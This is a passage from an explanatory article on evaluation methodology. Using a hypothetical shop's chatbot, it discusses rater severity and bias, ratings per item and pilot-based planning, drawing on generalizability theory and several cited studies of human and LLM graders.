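Whether the expert's severity counts as an error depends on what the shop wants to know. *Generalizability theory*, the branch of educational measurement that this formula comes from, estimates how well a score would hold up under other conditions the researcher considers equally acceptable, as *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) explains. If the head of customer support sets the shop's standard, no other rater is equally acceptable, so her severity adds no error and her standard error on 600 replies is 1.0. If the shop wants a score that any trained rater would reproduce, her standard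 error is 5.1.

The formula leaves out mistakes that all the raters share, such as an outdated idea of the returns period. These mistakes can bias the average without raising the standard error.

The case for judging each output once also depends on outputs being cheap to produce. The shop's replies are already in its logs, but an AI agent may need hours of computing to produce one output. With the standard deviations above and a fixed group of raters, judging each output twice becomes better once producing an output costs more than about 3.6 times as much as judging it once.

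### Comparing two chatbots

If the same person judges both chatbots, that person's severity largely cancels out of the comparison. Generalizability theory separates *relative* error, which can change the order of the things being compared, from *absolute* error, which also includes anything that raises or lowers every score.

Suppose the shop spends its 600 judgements on two chatbots' answers to the same 300 questions, and half of the variance in quality comes from question difficulty. That half cancels too, because the chatbots share the questions. If one expert judges everything, the variance of the difference is 2 × 200/300 + 2 × 225/300 = 2.83, so the standard error is 1.7 points.

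Differences in rater severity do not cancel if three raters judge the old chatbot and three others judge the new one. The variance then includes 25/3 for each group, and the standard error rises to 4.4. The six raters give a worse comparison than one expert only because the shop split them between the chatbots.

It also fails to cancel when raters are severe towards one chatbot in particular, as someone who dislikes long replies would be towards the wordier one. Suppose the amount by which raters favour one chatbot over the other has a standard deviation of three points:

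| Who judges the 600 replies | Standard error if raters differ only in severity | If they also favour different chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| One expert judges both chatbots | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| Six raters each judge both chatbots on 50 questions | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Three raters judge one chatbot, three judge the other | 4.4 | 4.7 |

A difference has to be about twice its standard error to be distinguishable from chance. In the right-hand column, the expert could confirm a lead of at least about seven points, and the six raters a lead of at least about four. Even if the expert read thousands more replies, the standard error would not fall below three, because her own taste would still affect every comparison.

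A rater who favours no chatbot can still distort the size of the difference between them. Someone who deducts twice as many points as a colleague for every fault will usually rank the chatbots in the same order but report twice the gap. Converting each rater's scores to z-scores can correct for this when each rater judges a similar mixture of replies.

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) measured the effect of taste among automated graders, using 350,000 judgements from nine language models that scored the answers of at least 42 systems from 0 to 5. On AlpacaEval 2, two graders scoring answers to the same 30 questions separated the systems as reliably as one grader scoring answers to 153. Even with unlimited questions, the smallest difference a single grader could reliably detect was between 0.40 and 1.09 points, depending on the benchmark. The median improvement in a sample of 60 from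 published papers was smaller, at 0.28 points.

Those limits are somewhat pessimistic because the nine graders included one chosen for being weak. With six current models, a single grader could reach the usual standard of reliability on three of the four sets of questions. The figures may be quite different for people, but with people too, only more graders can average out one grader's preference for a particular system. The extra graders don't have to read the same outputs as the first.

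### Showing several outputs together

When Anand had the graders choose the better of two answers instead of scoring each separately, their individual tastes almost stopped mattering and one grader was enough. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when it came second. A fair test therefore has to present each pair in both orders, or at least randomise the order.

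People can also judge faster when they see several outputs at once. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) asked professional translators to mark errors in English-to-Japanese translations and score each translation from 0 to 100. The average time per segment fell from 77.8 seconds when the translators saw one translation at a time to 53.7 seconds when they saw three together, probably because they read the source text less often. At those speeds, translators could make about 870 judgements in groups of three in the time they would need for 600 separate ones.

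Two translators' scores for the same segment differed by 20 points on average when they saw one translation at a time, and by 17 when they saw three together. The ranking became only slightly more stable. Zouhar and colleagues found little sign that position on the screen affected scores, but a translation scored slightly lower when shown beside a stronger one.

The format changed the average scores more than the ranking. A human translation rose from 75.5 points to 81.3, and from fifth place among ten to third. A team that switches format mid-year should not compare scores from before and after the switch.

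### Repeating the same study thousands of times

The formula favours one judgement per output, but it assumes raters and outputs are much more regular than they are. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) tested the advice on real ratings in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*. Professional translators marked errors in English-to-German and English-to-Chinese translations of 181 documents, each translated by 13 or 15 systems. Three translators rated every version of every document, which produced nearly 140,000 segment ratings.

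The researchers had three ratings of everything, so they could simulate smaller studies by selecting only some of the ratings. For example, they could select one rating for each of 100 documents, then select again to see what a repeat of that study would have found. They did this hundreds of times for each design.

To compare designs, they calculated the *stable ranking probability*, which is the share of pairs of simulated studies in which every statistically significant difference in the first study has the same direction in the second, whether or not it is significant there. For example, if system A is significantly better than B and C is significantly better than D in the first study, the second must also rank A above B and C above D.

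The test is strict. If a study found 60 significant differences, each with an independent 99% chance of reappearing in the same direction, all 60 would reappear only 55% of the time. However, a study that finds no significant differences automatically counts as stable, because it has nothing to contradict. But the researchers tried about a dozen other measures, including Kendall's tau, and all led to the same recommendations.

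Rating each document once gave consistently more stable results than rating half as many documents twice, which agrees with the formula. A second translator would have reduced the noise in each document's score, but the choice of documents caused more instability than the choice of translator.

Giving one translator every system's version of a document roughly doubled the stable ranking probability for English to German, compared with assigning versions freely. With free assignment, a lenient translator might judge most of one system's work. Having each translator judge equally many outputs from every system, but from different documents, worked much better than free assignment, though generally not as well as keeping each document together.

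The results on workload conflicted. In English to German, rankings were more stable when all the translators did equal shares. In English to Chinese, they were more stable when a few translators did most of the work. Riley and colleagues attribute this to a difference between the two groups of translators:

| Agreement between two translators' rankings of the systems (Kendall's tau) | English to German | English to Chinese |
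|---|---|---|
| On a single document | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Over all the documents both had rated | 0.69 | 0.85 |

The English-to-Chinese translators disagreed more about individual documents but reached similar rankings over many, so any one of them could produce much the same ranking by rating enough documents. Dividing the documents among more people left each person with fewer documents to average out their quirks.

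This explanation is plausible, but the simulation may also have contributed. In the most unequal English-to-Chinese studies, one of three translators rated each half of the documents. That allows only nine assignments, so about one in nine pairs of repeats would have used the same ratings and agreed automatically.

Riley and colleagues still recommend giving raters equal shares of the work, along with clear guidelines and training to reduce disagreement about individual documents. Neither result supports relying on one person, since even their studies with the most unequal shares used at least two or three translators.

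They also warn that a design that makes rankings more stable could move them further from the true ranking. An evaluation that ranked systems alphabetically would be perfectly stable. More realistically, a study that always used the same expert would reproduce that expert's biases every time.

The study covered only rankings by professional translators, with at most two ratings per output in each simulated study. A team that needs an accurate score for every output may need many more ratings. Riley and colleagues cite earlier research that needed at least 15 ratings from crowd workers to get close to a translation's true score.

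### Matching a spread of opinions

*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. It found that even five to ten ratings per item were too few for many common measures. With 1,000 items, a study needed at least 25 ratings per item, or 25,000 in all.

The study made a different kind of comparison, between models that predict people's ratings of how toxic or offensive online comments are. In a simulation, model A drew its ratings from the same distribution as the people, while model B drew from a slightly different one. The researchers then calculated how much data a significance test would need to detect that A was better.

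One of their measures was *mean absolute error*, the average distance between the model's rating of an item and the people's average rating of it. Suppose the shop is choosing between two automated graders that predict, on a five-point scale, how warm customers will find each reply. Grader A always predicts the true average, and grader B is always 0.3 points too high. Customers' ratings of each reply have a standard deviation of one point and, for simplicity, follow a normal curve.

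| Customers who rate each reply | A's apparent error | B's apparent error | A's lead with 2,500 ratings, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 6.2 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 6.6 |
| 25 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 7.6 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 9.4 |

Grader A makes no errors, but with one customer per reply it appears to be wrong by 0.80 points, because one customer's opinion is a poor estimate of the average. Adding replies would not lower that figure, because ratings that are too high and too low don't cancel in mean absolute error. Adding customers per reply does lower it, and makes the graders easier to tell apart even though the shop can then afford fewer replies.

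The table assumes that B is wrong by the same amount on every reply. In the bottom row, the shop would test the graders on only 25 replies. If B's errors varied from one reply to the next, those 25 could easily be misleading.

Buying more items worked better than buying more ratings per item for one of the measures, which Homan and colleagues call "Wins". It counts the items on which each model comes closer to the average human rating. If model A's error on an item is 0.10 and B's is 0.12, A wins that item. A few more ratings might change A's error to 0.11, but A would still win, so the extra precision often makes no difference.

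In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise for categorical ratings, such as toxic or not toxic, with budgets from 100 to 50,000 ratings. When they scored models by how often they matched the majority's answer, one or very few ratings per item usually worked best. When they compared the full spread of answers, the most significant results often came from dozens or hundreds of ratings per item. On at least one measure for each dataset, 1,000 ratings or fewer in total were enough.

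Some of these designs would be unwise in practice because they cover so few items. For a collection of toxic comments, the best way to use 1,000 ratings to compare the spread of answers was to collect 120 ratings per comment, which covers about eight comments. For one question about job-related tweets, the best use of 250 ratings was to collect 240 per tweet, which covers only one tweet. That can work in a simulation that generates every item from the same simple distribution, but a team that tested its chatbot on one reply would not learn how good its other replies are. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they have not checked their results by collecting new data.

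The answer also depended on the statistic. For the same measure of spread, confidence intervals tended to be narrowest with ten or fewer ratings per item, whereas significance tests tended to work best with far more.

### Accounting for each rater's habits

These simulations treated every rating as coming from a new person. In most real projects, each rater judges many items and brings the same habits to all of them. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) used data that recorded who gave each rating, so its simulations could keep each person's ratings together.

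One dataset, DICES, contains 350 chatbot conversations, all rated for safety by the same 123 people. When the simulation kept each person's ratings together, the best number of ratings per item, using mean absolute error, rose from 40 to 100 for these conversations and from nine to 20 for the toxic comments. The total number of ratings needed also rose, to as much as five times as many. For example, comparing models' accuracy on the toxic comments took 2,500 ratings instead of 500.

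The severity part of the formula explains why. If one harsh rater judges all 350 conversations, the harshness affects every rating, and adding conversations won't average it out. A simulation that treats those 350 ratings as coming from 350 people will make the study look more precise than it is.

But the figure of 100 is not good evidence that every conversation needs 100 raters. In that simulation, everyone rated every conversation, so a study with 100 ratings per conversation also had 100 raters in total. The improvement may have come from having more people, whether or not they rated the same conversations. One hundred was also the largest number tried, so the best number could be higher.

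For accuracy on the toxic comments, one rating per comment was still best, even with each rater's habits included.

The two lines of research therefore conflict less than they seem to. When translators' ratings are used directly to rank systems, an error on one document can cancel an error on another. When a model is tested on how well it predicts people's ratings, imprecise ratings of each item make good and bad models harder to tell apart. Korn and Welty, who worked on the simulations, give similar advice in *Building better AI benchmarks* (2026). They recommend buying more items to test whether a model matches the majority, and more raters per item to capture the range of opinion.

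Their statement that one, three or five raters per item is often not enough applies to the second aim. If a shop wants to know which chatbot follows its returns policy better, each reply has one right rating, so the shop can spend its money on more replies. Customers really do disagree about how warm a reply is, so a shop that wants to measure that disagreement needs many customers to rate each reply.

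### Choosing the numbers from a pilot

Few teams know their standard deviations in advance, but a small pilot can estimate them. The shop could plan its study as follows.

1. **Decide what to estimate and how precisely.** Suppose the shop wants its chatbot's average score with a standard error of two points. To compare two chatbots instead, it can have each rater judge both answers to a question and treat the difference as the score. The same formula then applies, with raters' tastes in place of their severity.

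2. **Have everyone judge the same outputs.** Six raters could each score the same 40 replies, for 240 judgements. They must work independently, and the replies should be a random sample of the traffic. For pass/fail verdicts, a pass can count as 100 and a fail as 0.

3. **Separate the variances.** To find each residual, take the score, subtract the reply's average and the rater's average, and add the overall average. Square the residuals, add them up and divide by (40 − 1) × (6 − 1) = 195. Suppose this gives 225. If the variance of the six raters' averages is 30.6, some of that is residual noise, so the severity variance is 30.6 − 225/40 ≈ 25. If the variance of the 40 replies' averages is 437.5, the output variance is 437.5 − 225/6 = 400.

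4. **Allow for a poor estimate of severity.** The pilot has 40 replies but only six raters. With so few, an estimated standard deviation of 5 points for severity is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 2.5 to 13. Using 12 raters on 20 replies costs the same 240 judgements and narrows the range to between about 2.6 and 10. The shop should repeat the next step with a higher figure to see what it would cost to be wrong.

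5. **Choose the number of raters first.** With six raters, the standard error cannot fall below √(25/6) ≈ 2.04, however many replies they judge, so the shop needs more people. Nine raters who share 600 different replies give √(400/600 + 25/9 + 225/600) ≈ 1.95. If the true standard deviation of severity were 10, the same plan would give 3.5, and the shop would need 34 raters or better training.

6. **Judge a subsample twice.** If raters judge every reply only once, the shop can't measure their agreement. It could instead use 540 replies and have a second rater judge 60 of them, chosen at random, which keeps the total at 600. The standard error rises only from 1.95 to about 1.98. The shop should vary the pairs so that each rater overlaps with several others, and should not tell raters which replies will get a second judgement. Sixty pairs would reveal a fall in agreement from 80% to 60%, but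 probably not one from 80% to 75%.

7. **Check the plan against the results.** The shop can draw random halves of its finished data and see whether each gives the same answer. Anand, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation*, did something similar with over 120,000 comparisons of synthetic speech in Indian languages. The ranking of seven systems settled with about 100 raters, while their scores were still fairly uncertain.

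The first additional rater usually helps the most. If the variance in rater severity is 25, a second rater reduces the variance of the average by 12.5, and a third reduces it by only another 4.2. Essay marking shows the same pattern. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) estimated the variances for human markers and projected how reliable students' scores would be with one to four essays and one to four markers. The projected reliability with two essays and two markers was 0.81, where 1 is perfect, and adding a second marker improved reliability more than adding a third or fourth.

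A team choosing among many versions need not spend equally on all of them. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, propose using quick thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings to find the promising versions, then directly comparing those close to the cutoff. In their simulations, this beat the few existing methods. If the shop had 20 versions of its chatbot and wanted the best three, it could stop judging the clearly bad ones after a few dozen replies each and use the rest of its 600 judgements on the others.
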